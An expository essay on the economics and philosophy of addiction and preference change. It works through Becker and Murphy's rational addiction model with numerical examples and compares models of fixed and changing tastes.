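To work out how consumption changes over time, Becker and Murphy assume that utility and earnings are quadratic, that life is infinite and that σ equals the interest rate. Once the consumer has chosen the best y, what she gets at each moment depends only on c and S:

F = a_c·c + a_S·S + ½·a_cc·c² + ½·a_SS·S² + a_cS·c·S − μpc

Here μ is the utility value of a dollar. The coefficient a_cc is negative because each extra cigarette adds less utility than the one before. For a harmful good, a negative a_SS means each extra unit of stock does more harm than the last. The coefficient a_cS is the amount by which one more unit of stock raises the marginal utility of a cigarette. It can be positive even if the stock makes the smoker worse off overall, because a long habit can lower the utility of going without a cigarette more than it lowers the utility of smoking one.

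It might seem that a positive a_cS would be enough for addiction, but a larger stock also raises the full price. Suppose a smoker has one extra unit of stock and considers smoking the same amount as before. Her marginal utility has risen by a_cS. However, a cigarette now adds to a stock that is already larger, so it does more harm than it would have done. The extra harm is −a_SS a year at first. It then shrinks for three reasons: the unit she adds fades at rate δ, the extra unit she already had fades at rate δ, and she discounts the future at rate σ. In total, the full price (measured in utility) rises by

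−a_SS ∫₀^∞ e^(−(σ+2δ)t) dt = −a_SS/(σ + 2δ)

She will smoke more only if her marginal utility has risen by more than this:

(σ + 2δ)·a_cS > −a_SS

This condition is adjacent complementarity, a concept that Becker and Murphy take from Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal's work on economic growth. Since the right-hand side is positive, addiction requires a_cS to be positive, but a small positive value is not enough. Impatience and rapid fading make the condition easier to meet because they reduce the weight of future harm.

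### A worked example

As an illustration, let σ = δ = 0.5, a_cc = −1 and a_SS = −0.5625. The condition then requires a_cS to exceed 0.5625/1.5, or 0.375.

To find the whole path, we substitute c = dS/dt + δS into F and look for the path of S that maximises the discounted total. The standard condition for such a path, the Euler equation, is

d²S/dt² − σ·dS/dt − B·S = constant

B = δ(σ + δ) + (σ + 2δ)·a_cS/a_cc + a_SS/a_cc

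The solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ is a root of λ² − σλ − B = 0. The larger root would make the stock grow too fast for the plan to be optimal, which leaves

λ = (σ − √(σ² + 4B))/2

If S* is the steady state, the stock at which consumption exactly replaces what fades, then the best level of consumption is

c = (δ + λ)·S − λ·S*

Each extra unit of stock therefore changes consumption by δ + λ. With a_cS at 0.5,

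B = 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.5625 = 0.3125

λ = (0.5 − √1.5)/2 = −0.362

and one more unit of stock raises consumption by 0.138.

| a_cS | B | Smaller root λ | Change in consumption per unit of stock | As the stock grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6125 | −0.572 | −0.072 | Consumption falls |
| 0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.362 | +0.138 | Consumption rises to a stable level |
| 0.72 | −0.0175 | +0.038 | +0.538 | Consumption keeps rising |

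Suppose the remaining coefficients put the steady state at a stock of 10 in each case, so that steady consumption is 5 a year. With a_cS at 0.3, someone who starts with no stock consumes 5.7 at first and then gradually reduces her consumption towards 5, even though each unit of stock makes the good more tempting. With a_cS at 0.5, she starts at 3.6 and gradually increases her consumption towards 5.

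With a_cS at 0.72, B is negative and the steady state, a stock of 10, is unstable. At a stock of 11 she consumes 5.54 a year while 5.5 fades, so the stock grows. At a stock of 9 she consumes 4.46 while 4.5 fades, so it shrinks. Its distance from 10 doubles about every 18 years in either case.

Becker and Murphy regard unstable steady states as essential to the theory because they become more likely as addiction gets stronger. If the harm also includes a suitable cubic term, there can be an unstable steady state at a low stock and a stable one at a higher stock. People below the unstable state drift towards abstaining, and people above it move towards the stable one, so few remain light users. Becker and Murphy think cigarettes and cocaine show this pattern. Alcohol consumption is spread more evenly, presumably because many drinkers are not addicted.

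### Prices now and later

The smoker with a_cS at 0.5 has settled at 5 units a year. The price then rises unexpectedly and permanently, by just enough to lower her steady consumption to 4. As in Becker and Murphy's derivation, she is compensated so that the value of a dollar to her stays the same. Her stock is still 10 on the first day, so she cuts down only to 4.28. The rest of the fall comes as her stock shrinks. For someone with a_cS at 0.3, the same price rise would cut consumption to 4.42 at once, and it would then recover slightly to 4.49. Consumption responds more in the long run than in the short run only if there is adjacent complementarity.

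The long-run response of steady consumption to the price is

dc*/dp = μδ(σ + δ)/(a_cc·B)

If the steady state is stable, a stronger addiction means a smaller B and so a larger response to a price change. If it is unstable, a price change shifts the threshold that separates people who drift towards abstaining from those who become heavy users. A price cut lowers this threshold and can turn everyone between the old and new thresholds into heavy users.

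These results change the predicted effects of drug policy. Stigler and Becker had predicted that taxes and prison sentences would mostly make people addicted to harmful goods poorer. Becker and Murphy conclude that punishments severe enough to raise the price of heroin greatly would also greatly reduce its use in the long run. They suggest that addicts seem indifferent to price because people notice only the short-run response. Still, when Clement (2009) asked Murphy about prohibition in *Interview with Kevin Murphy*, he did not think demand for drugs was very elastic. In his illustration, a fourfold rise in price halves consumption, so users spend twice as much.

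Expected future prices also affect current consumption. If the government announces the same cigarette price rise a year in advance, the smoker with a_cS at 0.5 cuts down from 5 to 4.96 at once, reaches 4.89 just before the rise, and drops to 4.27 when it takes effect. She cuts down early because she expects to smoke less next year, which makes a smoking habit worth less to her. Similarly, a forward-looking viewer who heard that her video app would close in a year would have less reason to build up a chess habit now. The smoker with a_cS at 0.3 would instead smoke slightly more before the price rose.

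A temporary price rise therefore has less effect than a permanent one, even on the first day. If the smoker with a_cS at 0.5 thought the higher price would last only a moment, she would cut down to 4.38 instead of 4.28. For the same reason, Becker and Murphy expect a short burst of drug enforcement to have little effect.

### Foresight and myopia

Like Pollak's concert-goer, a myopic smoker forms habits without considering how today's consumption will affect her later. We can add her to the worked example by having her choose c to maximise F today and ignore A. Each extra unit of stock then raises her consumption by a_cS/(−a_cc), which is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.72 in the three cases, compared with −0.07, 0.14 and 0.54 for the forward-looking smoker. So when a_cS is 0.3, the myopic smoker smokes more as her stock grows, while the forward-looking one smokes less. When a_cS is 0.5, each extra unit of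 stock raises the myopic smoker's consumption by as much as it raises the amount of stock that fades, so she has no stable level to settle at.

Myopic and forward-looking addicts both respond more to a price change in the long run than in the short run, so this prediction can't tell them apart. But a forward-looking smoker cuts back when a future price rise is announced, while a myopic smoker carries on as before until the price goes up. Becker and Murphy call this difference a major way to distinguish rational addiction from myopic habit, and economists have since used it in many tests. Murphy told Clement that the cigarette data were "a 75 percent victory" for the rational model, because smokers responded to future prices, but by less than the theory predicted.

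But even a smoker who ignored future prices would not refute the theory, because Becker and Murphy place no upper limit on σ. As σ grows, A shrinks towards zero and the forward-looking consumer becomes the myopic one. Becker and Murphy ask whether someone who largely neglects the future deserves to be called rational. They also offer another interpretation of σ, for people who do not discount the future but will die. Such a person behaves roughly as if σ were one divided by her remaining years, which is 0.02 with fifty years left and 0.2 with five. Old people can therefore be rationally short-sighted, but this doesn't explain a teenager who ignores the future, since she has most of her life ahead of her.

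The theory would be easier to refute if the discount rate σ also had to fit the person's other decisions. A smoker who ignores next year's cigarette prices but saves carefully for retirement is hard to describe with a single discount rate. Other economists, including Gruber and Köszegi (2001), have modelled addicts who look ahead but change their plans when the time comes to carry them out.

### Why strong addictions end abruptly

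If a_cS rises above 0.75 in the worked example, a_cS² exceeds a_cc·a_SS and utility is no longer jointly concave in c and S. Joint concavity means that a compromise between two plans gives at least the average of their utilities. Without it, a compromise can be worse than either plan. A smoker with a long habit may get a lot of utility from heavy smoking, and someone with no habit may be content without cigarettes, but a person who smokes moderately could suffer both from the habit and from having too few cigarettes to satisfy it.

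Becker and Murphy illustrate this with a good that a person can consume at any rate between zero and some maximum. At one critical stock, three plans satisfy the usual conditions for an optimum: abstaining, consuming the maximum and holding the stock steady. Only the first two can be best. A person just above the critical stock plans to consume heavily in the future, which makes heavy consumption worthwhile today. If a health scare or a small price rise takes her just below it, she plans to abstain, so she has little reason to maintain the habit now. She stops at once, accepting severe discomfort for a larger gain later.

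Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only "with cold turkey", and that weak will is not needed to explain this. Smith and Tasnádi (2007) note in *A Theory of Natural Addiction* that doctors often use methadone, a milder opioid, to wean people off heroin, a practice that fits this conclusion less well. Becker and Murphy could reply that methadone makes giving up heroin less painful in the short run, so heroin use can still stop suddenly. But if both drugs count as one addictive good, the addiction ends gradually.

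The theory also allows for failed attempts to quit. A smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging before she finds a bearable way to stop. Becker and Murphy compare heavy smokers who say that they want to quit but cannot to single people who say that they want to marry but cannot. They argue that both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently greater than the short-term costs. This is plausible for a smoker who is still looking for a method, but less so for one who throws away a full packet every night and buys another every morning.

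Becker and Murphy can explain binges by adding a second stock. In their example, eating builds up both an appetite for food, which makes further eating more attractive, and body weight, which makes it less attractive. Appetite grows and fades faster than weight. A person eats more and more until she has gained enough weight to make her cut down. Her appetite then fades before her weight does, and once she is thin enough, the cycle starts again. She is following one plan throughout, though she may look like someone whose resolve keeps breaking.

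### Temporary stress and lasting addiction

A temporary event can have permanent effects if it pushes someone's stock past an unstable steady state. The philosopher Richard Holton (2009), in *Addiction I*, a set of lecture notes, explains the idea with a simplified example that he takes from Skog (1999), in *Rationality, Irrationality, and Addiction*. In each period a person either uses a drug or abstains. Her utility is:

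- 80 if she abstains and did not use the drug in the previous period
- 100 the first time she uses it
- 70 each time she continues
- 40 in the first period after she stops, because of withdrawal.

Suppose each period counts 0.7 times as much as the one before. If a person has never used the drug, abstaining for good is worth 266.7 and using it from now on is worth 263.3, so she abstains. If she is already a user, continuing is worth 233.3 and stopping is worth 226.7, so she continues. Both choices are optimal under the same utility numbers.

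Suppose she now has a bad period, perhaps after losing a job, in which abstaining gives her only 70 instead of 80. Abstaining for good is then worth 256.7, using the drug once and then stopping is worth 258.7, and starting and continuing is still worth 263.3, so she starts. When life returns to normal, she goes on using and gets 70 a period for the rest of her life instead of the 80 she used to have.

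The outcome depends on how patient the person is. In Holton's figures for other discount factors, a person with a factor of 0.9 would never start in normal times, and would stop if she were already a user. At 0.6 she would start even without stress. Holton doubts that we should call her addicted in that case, since she would start again if she could go back.

Becker and Murphy apply the same reasoning to soldiers who took up heroin in Vietnam. Most addicted soldiers quit after returning to the United States, but many did not, and others switched to alcohol. In the theory, soldiers with the same utility function could either quit or stay addicted if they had experienced different amounts of stress or come home with different stocks of consumption capital.

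### The happy addict

Critics of the 1977 article, including the economist Gordon Winston, objected that it portrayed addicts as happy, whereas real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy. Divorce or bereavement lowers a person's utility and also makes drinking more attractive. Someone who drinks for this reason is miserable, but would be even more miserable if prevented from drinking.

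This reply explains why an addict might be unhappy, but not why she might think she had made a mistake. The user in Holton's example may wish she had never started, since she would be better off now. But if she went through the same bad period again, knowing what she knows today, she would make the same choice. Many addicts, however, seem to think they should have chosen differently.

Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, drop the assumption that people know how addictive a good will be for them. In their model, the good harms some people more than others, and a person finds out which group she is in only by consuming it. Someone who takes a reasonable gamble and turns out to be vulnerable will regret both her consumption and her first estimate of the danger. Her regret comes from a change in her beliefs, since her preferences are stable throughout.

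Holton describes two other explanations, in which people are mistaken from the start. Richard Herrnstein and Drazen Prelec suggest that people underestimate how much tolerance and withdrawal they will suffer. George Loewenstein suggests that they underestimate how strongly cravings will affect them, and that those cravings later lead them to act irrationally. Both explain regret, but in Loewenstein's the addict is not rational throughout. According to Smith and Tasnádi, later models that add uncertainty, poor self-control or emotional states still keep adjacent complementarity.

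In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, Rogeberg (2004) calls rational addiction theories unfalsifiable and says they rest on wildly inaccurate assumptions, which economists defend with ad hoc stories. As with the 1977 theory, "unfalsifiable" is too strong for a version with fixed parameter values, but the charge is more justified against the theory as a whole, because its defenders can raise σ or add another stock.

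### Does the theory deny that preferences change?

Becker and Murphy argue that "more than language is involved" in the difference between their theory and one in which stress or past use changes a person's preferences, though they expect readers to suspect otherwise. Their theory gives each person one self with one plan, while in many rival theories, they point out, different personalities fight for control of one person. In those theories, a drinker's sober self joins Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken the self that wants to drink.

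The two approaches can predict different behaviour. Suppose a drinker expects a difficult divorce next year. In Becker and Murphy's theory, if she expects to drink more then, she has reason to drink more now. She would never give up anything merely to remove a future option, because she expects to agree with her later choice. If her present and future preferences conflict, however, she might pour away her whisky while sober to keep herself from drinking it later. Joining a clinic would fit either approach, since even a drinker with consistent preferences may want help with withdrawal.

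So Becker and Murphy are right that they disagree with these rivals about more than words, but the disagreement is about whether a person's wants conflict, not whether they change. A person could be torn between the same two sets of wants all her life. Her wants could also change without conflicting, and Becker and Murphy's contrast with divided selves doesn't rule this out. For example, a drinker's desire for alcohol might really grow each time she drinks. She might foresee this and care about how well her future self will satisfy the desires she has by then. If u(y, c, S) describes her desires at each level of S, she solves the same problem as Becker and Murphy's addict and drinks as much as that addict does each day.

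One of their own additions makes the distinction harder to draw. Under the original equation for the stock, every teenager who had never smoked would have a stock of zero, which Becker and Murphy find unattractive because such teenagers plainly differ in how readily they take up smoking. They therefore let events in a person's life add to the stock directly:

dS/dt = c + Z − δS

where Z is the rate of such events. A person can now have consumption capital for a drug that she has never tried. When the stock came only from past consumption, an economist could at least estimate it from a record of what she had consumed. If a bereavement can also raise S, and we know this only because she has begun to want a drink, it is hard to see what we add by calling the change capital instead of a change in what she wants.

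## What would count as a genuine change of preference

If a bereavement makes someone want a drink, an economist can say either that it added to her consumption capital or that it changed her preferences. To choose between these descriptions, we need an account of her preferences that does more than restate her choices.

Philosophers usually begin with the fact that some preferences derive from others. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe a person choosing between two lottery tickets. She is indifferent until she learns that the left one has the winning number, and then she prefers it. If the prize is $1,000 and she had given each ticket one chance in a thousand, the news raises the left ticket's value to her from $1 to $1,000 and reduces the right one's from $1 to nothing. Like the toothpaste buyer's choice of brand, her preference for the left ticket is derived.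 It follows from her preference for winning and her belief about which ticket will win, and only the belief has changed.

In Strohmaier and Messerli's account, a preference is fundamental if it does not rest on any other preference. We can look for one by asking a person why she prefers one thing to another, then why she has the preference she gave as her reason, and so on until she can only answer that she likes it more. They argue that the questions must end somewhere, because otherwise a finite brain would have to store infinitely many preferences or the answers would be circular. For example, someone might prefer philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money, and prefer thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance.

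New information cannot give a person a reason to change a fundamental preference, but it can cause the preference to change. In another of their examples, a sociable person learns from a letter that someone she loved has died, and she loses her taste for social events. If she had learned instead that her friends would no longer attend, staying at home would have followed from what she already wanted. The news of the death changed her preference itself, but it does not explain that change in the way that the winning number explains the choice of ticket.

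Strohmaier and Messerli also consider the objection that all preferences depend on circumstances. For example, people want to be rich, but not if their wealth would provoke others to kill them. We can answer much of this objection by describing outcomes fully, since being rich and safe is then a different outcome from being rich and murdered. But the more finely we divide outcomes, the easier it becomes to treat any change of preference as new information about which outcome to expect.

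### Bradley's three models

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, asks how far fixed and universal tastes can explain behaviour. The article compares three models. In classical conditioning, only a person's information changes. In Jeffrey conditioning, her prior beliefs can change too. In generalised conditioning, her fundamental desires can also change.

Suppose the chess viewer can watch either a chess match or a cooking show one evening. A close match is worth 10 to her, a one-sided match 2 and the cooking show 7. She thinks that evenly matched players produce a close match three times in four, and unequal players one time in four. She has no idea whether these players are evenly matched, so she puts the chance of a close match at 0.5. The chess is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 to her, so she chooses the cooking show.

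Now suppose she reads that the players are evenly matched. In classical conditioning, she adopts the beliefs she already held conditional on this being true. The chance of a close match becomes 0.75 and the chess is worth 8, so she switches to chess.

In the second model, her probabilities can change without her learning anything for certain. For example, she might vaguely remember seeing the two players side by side in the rankings and raise her probability that they are evenly matched from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of a close match is then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and the chess is worth 7.6. Thinking the matter over could have the same effect.

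In the third model, her beliefs can stay as they were while her desires change. Suppose she has come to enjoy suspense, so that watching a close contest of any kind is worth 4 more to her than it was. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives a formula that covers this case and the other two:

w(X) = Σᵢ [v(XAᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] · q(Aᵢ | X)

Here v is the value she put on something before the change, w is its value afterwards, and q is her new probability. Exactly one of the cases Aᵢ will be true, and XAᵢ means that X and Aᵢ are both true. When only her beliefs change, the difference w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ) is the same for every case, so it does not affect her ranking. In the suspense example, the difference is 4 if she watches a close contest and 0 if she does not (leaving out a constant that shifts every option equally). The chess is now worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.

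| Model | Chance of a close match | Value of a close match | Value of the chess | Value of the cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Classical conditioning | 0.75 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Jeffrey conditioning | 0.7 | 10 | 7.6 | 7 |
| Generalised conditioning | 0.5 | 14 | 8 | 7 |

Her choice of chess that evening fits all three models, but her other choices might help distinguish them. If a tennis match has one chance in four of being close, her new liking for suspense raises its value to her by 4 × 0.25 = 1, whereas news about tonight's chess players doesn't change the value of tennis. A defender of fixed tastes could reply that she has learned she enjoys suspense. Learning this would also raise the value of tennis, so the defender would have to show that she had been wrong about her own tastes before.

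The third model is the most general, which makes it hard to refute. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) reports Bradley's result that for any two states of mind, there is some set of cases for which generalised conditioning leads from the first to the second. So if we can choose the cases after seeing what the viewer does, the model will fit whatever she does. We could make the prediction about tennis only because we said in advance that her desire for close contests had changed and that her preferences among close contests had not.

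Grüne-Yanoff also objects that Bradley's model may not specify how people should adjust their other preferences when one changes. Suppose a diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, but comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan after trying some new dishes. She can put Chinese first and still prefer Afghan to Bangladeshi, put Chinese second and still prefer Bangladeshi to Chinese, or reverse her whole ranking. The model allows all three. Grüne-Yanoff thinks she should change no more than she has to, which counts against the complete reversal. Such a rule would also limit what economists could explain by a change of taste.

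### What a person responds to

Generalised conditioning shows how a change in one desire spreads to others, but not what the first change consists in. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, propose that people judge options only on certain dimensions, which they call motivationally salient. If S is the set of dimensions that currently motivate a person, the utility of an option x is

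u_S(x) = Σ_{j ∈ S} v_j(x_j)

where x_j is the option's position on dimension j and v_j is the value she gives to that position. When S gains or loses a dimension, her preferences can change even though she has learned nothing.

Dietrich and List describe a wine drinker who at first cares about such things as sweetness and price, and later comes to care about acidity. We can give her a choice between a cheap house wine and an expensive estate wine:

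| Value to the drinker | House wine | Estate wine |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 2 | 3 |
| Price | 5 | 1 |
| Acidity | 1 | 5 |
| Total for sweetness and price | 7 | 4 |
| Total for all three | 8 | 9 |
| Total for sweetness alone | 2 | 3 |

When only sweetness and price motivate her, she prefers the house wine by 7 to 4. Once acidity motivates her too, she prefers the estate wine by 9 to 8. She may have known all along which wine was more acidic, since she could have read it on the label, but the difference did not matter to her before.

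The model restricts how her preferences can vary with the dimensions that motivate her. With three dimensions, there are eight possible sets that could motivate her, and without restrictions an economist could invent a separate utility function for each. Dietrich and List assume that a person is indifferent between options that are alike on every salient dimension and, roughly, that a newly salient dimension can change her preference between two options only if they differ on it. They prove that, if at least three dimensions can make a difference to her, these assumptions hold exactly when one fixed value scale per dimension generates her preferences for every set. So if we know the drinker's three scales, we can predict that she would be indifferent between the wines if only price and acidity motivated her, and that she would never choose the house wine if only sweetness and acidity did.

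Preferences can also change because a dimension stops mattering. If the drinker stopped caring about price, sweetness alone would lead her to choose the estate wine. If she later lost interest in acidity instead, she would go back to the house wine while still knowing which wine was sharper. Dietrich and List think this is hard to explain as learning, because people who update their beliefs in the classical way do not unlearn facts. Their own example is a poor person who becomes rich and stops caring about how policies or products bear on poverty, although she remembers everything she knew about it.

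This is a good argument against classical conditioning, but it works less well against the alternatives. As Bradley points out, a person can undo a change in her beliefs if she never became completely certain, so Jeffrey conditioning allows preferences to change back. Consumption capital can also fade. The newly rich person is a poor example because her income has changed. An economist who assumes fixed tastes would expect her to worry less about prices and, if she votes in her own interest, to care less about benefits for the poor. A clearer case would be someone who stopped caring about poverty while her income, beliefs and skills stayed the same.

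How much the model explains also depends on how we find out which dimensions are salient. Dietrich and List allow two readings. On the first, salience is a psychological fact about how a person perceives or thinks about her options, and the assumptions are claims we could test. On the second, the assumptions are rules for choosing the right list of dimensions, so if a drinker's choices broke them, we would conclude that our list was wrong. This second reading gives a modeller much the same freedom that critics found in Stigler and Becker's commodities.

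### Mental states or patterns of choice

Whether there is a fact about which model is right depends on what a preference is. Strohmaier and Messerli are mentalists, who think a preference is a mental state that helps cause a person's choices, whereas behaviourists think a preference only summarises those choices. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) opposes attempts to revive the behaviourist view that preferences are "just patterns in choice-behavior".

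The main objection to behaviourism is that a summary of someone's choices cannot explain them. If "she prefers David Bowie" means only that she plays his songs, it doesn't explain why she plays them. Choices also depend on beliefs, so a person who picks the losing lottery ticket may want the prize as much as the person who picks the winning one. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that economists already treat preferences as a person's overall evaluations of her options when they use them to explain and predict what she does.

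A behaviourist can still attribute different preferences to people who behave alike, if the pattern of choices includes what each would do in other circumstances. Strohmaier and Messerli compare someone who does good because she wants to obey God, and believes that God commands it, with someone who obeys God because she wants to do good. The two might behave identically for years, but if both lost their faith, only the first would lose her reason for doing good.

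The two views differ when a model with fixed tastes and a model with changing tastes predict the same choices for a person in all possible circumstances. Only a mentalist can then say that one model is true and the other false, and a mentalist who thinks choices are our only evidence of preferences could never find out which one is true.

Strohmaier and Messerli think we have other evidence. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if heavy use left all the fundamental ones untouched. They make similar points about sleep deprivation, brain damage, pregnancy and the growth of children, and object that Stigler and Becker give no reason to doubt such effects. The argument makes fundamental change likely, but it cannot show that fundamental preferences changed in any particular case. Tolerance to a drug and skill at chess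 are also states of the nervous system, so a change in the brain could be a change in consumption capital. To tell the difference, we would need to know which brain states are preferences, and neither side has a way to find out.

Their other argument concerns simplicity. A model with changing tastes usually includes the fixed-taste model as a special case, so it is at least as general. Stigler and Becker therefore have to rely on the claim that fixed tastes explain the same behaviour more simply. Strohmaier and Messerli quote Bradley's reply that the extra beliefs needed to keep tastes fixed may be as arbitrary as the changes in taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. This seems right, but it means we have to compare the explanations case by case. Strohmaier and Messerli also admit that someone too ready to believe in changing tastes might have missed the role of social distinction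 in fashion.

### Four hard cases

Dietrich and List's strongest example is a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. The best explanation in terms of information is that the crash taught him how easily he could die. But he already knew that people die, and surviving one crash gives a man of fifty little reason to revise his life expectancy. Even if he did, expecting a shorter life would give him as much reason to buy a yacht as to give to charity. To explain why he chose charity, we would also have to assume he came to believe that giving is more satisfying than he had thought, and the crash gave him no evidence of that.

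Bradley's account of learning leaves room for such cases. Conditioning describes only the rational effects of what someone learns, and the way she learns it can have effects of its own. In one of Bradley's examples, a person discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. If the businessman had only read about the crash in a newspaper, he might have carried on as before. An economist might say instead that the crash added to his stock of some kind of capital, but as with the bereaved drinker, we would have no evidence of that capital apart from the change it is meant to explain.

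In Dietrich and List's second case, a person with racist preferences gives them up after befriending a neighbour of another background. The informational explanation is more plausible here, because many prejudices rest on false beliefs. But suppose he expects nine in ten members of the group to be hostile, and is as sure of this as if he had met ten of them and found nine hostile. One friendly neighbour should lower his estimate to nine in eleven, or about 82%, and it would take eight to lower it to half. So if a single friendship removes his prejudice, either his beliefs have changed more than the evidence warrants, or something other than his beliefs has changed.

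Jeffrey conditioning can accommodate a large shift in his beliefs, which may have happened because the friendship made him doubt all his earlier impressions. But we must then assume that he rethought those impressions, which he may not remember doing. Consumption capital could explain how he became good at getting on with his neighbour, but not why he now treats strangers from the same background better. One could test the informational explanation by giving similar people the same facts in writing. If their preferences changed as much as his, the preferences were probably derived. If only people who made friends changed, the facts alone would not explain the change.

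Capital and prices can often explain why people's behaviour changes as they age. A woman who went dancing every week at twenty-five and stays at home at sixty may now need two days to recover instead of one morning. The full price of a night out has risen, and we can measure her recovery time without looking at how often she goes out, so this case poses little difficulty for the fixed-taste view. However, Dietrich and List mean physiological changes that affect what people want, and puberty is harder to explain through capital and prices. A ten-year-old might find romance unappealing even after hearing a full and accurate account of it, but want it badly at fifteen. We could call hormones an input to the production of romantic enjoyment. But if every bodily change that alters what someone wants counts as an input, no bodily change could ever count as a change in tastes.

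Strohmaier and Messerli concede that existing models of preference change may not describe changes such as growing up very well. Dietrich and List can say that romance has become salient to the fifteen-year-old, but they deliberately leave open why a dimension gains or loses salience.

A newly trained ear is the strongest case for Stigler and Becker. Training makes each hour of listening yield more appreciation, and we can test the skill separately by asking the listener to pick out a melody or name a chord. But "appreciation" may cover two different enjoyments. Before her training, the listener may have enjoyed tunes she could hum, and now she may enjoy hearing four voices interweave. To say that she has become better at producing one unchanging commodity, we have to assume that these are the same enjoyment in different amounts.

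The listener could also keep her skill, still hear everything she used to hear in music, and no longer care for it. Her capital and knowledge would be intact, which makes this a better example of lost salience than the newly rich person. A defender of fixed tastes could suggest that she has had enough music for the moment, and that would be the better explanation if her interest returned after a month's rest. If it never returned, the defender would have to find a second stock, such as boredom, that had grown while her skill remained.

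### Experiences that a description cannot convey

So far, the test for a genuine change has been whether a person would already have had her current preference if she had been fully informed beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a problem for this test. Paul distinguishes experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, such as what an unfamiliar fruit tastes like, from experiences that change her core preferences. Some experiences may do both, and the best-known example is having a child.

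If no description can convey what it is like to hear music with a trained ear, we cannot give the untrained listener the information that the test requires. We can tell her that she will notice the inner voices and that other people find this moving, but not what it will be like for her. Her later enthusiasm could then come from a new desire or from a fact about the experience that she could learn only by having it, and we could not find out which by asking her beforehand.

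Before her training, she may have had no settled preference between trained listening and her other pleasures, because she could not imagine trained listening well enough to compare them. If so, the training gave her a new preference, and Strohmaier and Messerli count gaining a fundamental preference as a fundamental change, just as they do reversing one. But if something about her already determined how she would rank the experience once she had it, she only learned from the training what she had preferred all along.

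## When fixed and changing preferences fit the same choices

If training gives one listener a new preference and reveals an old one in another, the two might still choose the same music for the rest of their lives. Choices shaped by ordinary experiences can also fit both explanations. An economist can write down one fixed utility function that yields the same choices as any person's changing preferences, and the proof takes only a few lines.

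### One function for every history

Let h be a person's history, meaning everything that has happened to her so far, including what an app has shown her. Suppose that her tastes change, so that after history h she gives each option x the value u_h(x) and chooses the option with the highest value. Now define

U(x, h) = u_h(x)

U is a single, unchanging function of x and h. After any history h, the option that maximises U(x, h) also maximises u_h(x), so both descriptions imply the same choice from any set of options. Conversely, given a fixed function U(x, h), we can call the ranking it produces after each history the person's tastes at that time. Her tastes then change whenever her history changes the ranking.

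Consumption capital summarizes the history. An economist who writes U(x, S) instead of U(x, h) claims that the past matters only through the stock S, which could be false. If a viewer would choose differently after two histories that leave her with the same stock, the economist has to add a second stock or give up the claim. The economist can add any number of stocks, and once they together record the whole history, the model is back to the equation above.

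The proof even covers the drinker who pours away her whisky while sober. Pouring it away is one of her options that evening, and U is higher for pouring it away than for keeping it. But U(x, h) ranks only her current options, and it doesn't show whether she is planning for the future.

Jacobs reports a related result for people who do plan ahead. Spinnewyn showed in 1981 that an economist can turn any model of a forward-looking person with habits into a model without habits by redefining prices and initial wealth. For example, take a concert-goer with $100 to spend over two years, who will come to need half of whatever she spends in the first year. If she spends c₁ and then c₂, what she enjoys is n₁ = c₁ in the first year and n₂ = c₂ − 0.5c₁ in the second. Her budget, c₁ + c₂ = 100, becomes

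1.5n₁ + n₂ = 100

In this version she has no habits, but a dollar's worth of enjoyment costs $1.50 in the first year. If she had started with a habit that made $10 of concerts necessary, the right-hand side would be 85, as if she were $15 poorer.

### The chess viewer in numbers

Each evening, let the viewer choose between a chess video and a music video. If her tastes change, chess is worth 1 to her at first and 3 after a month of exposure, while music is worth 2 throughout. If her tastes are fixed, her utility function is

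U(chess, S) = 1 + 2S and U(music) = 2

and the month raises her stock of chess skill, S, from 0 to 1. Both models predict that she will choose music at the start and chess at the end.

We can separate the two explanations by also assuming that skill fades without practice, so that S falls to 0.4 after a month without chess. Chess is then worth only 1.8 to a viewer with fixed tastes, so she goes back to music, while a viewer whose tastes have changed for good still chooses chess.

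| | Chess, changed tastes | Chess, fixed tastes | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After a month of chess | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After a month's break, if skill fades | 3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| After a month's break, if skill lasts | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If she chooses chess after the break, however, a defender of fixed tastes can drop the new assumption that S decays. S then stays at 1, chess is still worth 3, and the two models again predict the same choice. If she chooses music, a defender of changing tastes can say that her new taste faded from 3 to 1.8. The break would show whether the effect of the exposure lasted, but either side could accept either result.

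Defenders of fixed tastes make their model easier to refute if they state the rate of decay in advance. If S shrinks to 0.4 of its value every month, chess is still worth about 2.3 after two weeks, and music overtakes it after about 23 days. If a viewer went back to music after a week, or still chose chess after a three-month break, this version of the model would be wrong about her.

### Restrictions that can break the tie

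A rate of decay is one of several restrictions that can make a fixed-taste model testable. Each of them needs assumptions of its own.

| Restriction | What would count against the model | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A law of motion for the stock | She still chooses chess long after her skill should have faded | The stock grows and fades at stated rates, and nothing else adds to it |
| Foresight | News about next month's videos makes no difference to what she watches tonight | She believes the news and cares enough about next month |
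| Price responses | Her response to longer advertisements implies one elasticity, and her response to new skill implies another | Skill enters the recipe in a stated way, and the elasticity stays the same |
| One function for all people | Two viewers with the same skill, facing the same prices, choose differently | The measure of skill leaves out nothing that matters |
| Independent measures of skill or belief | Her choices change, but her quiz scores and forecasts do not | The quiz or forecast measures what affects her choices |

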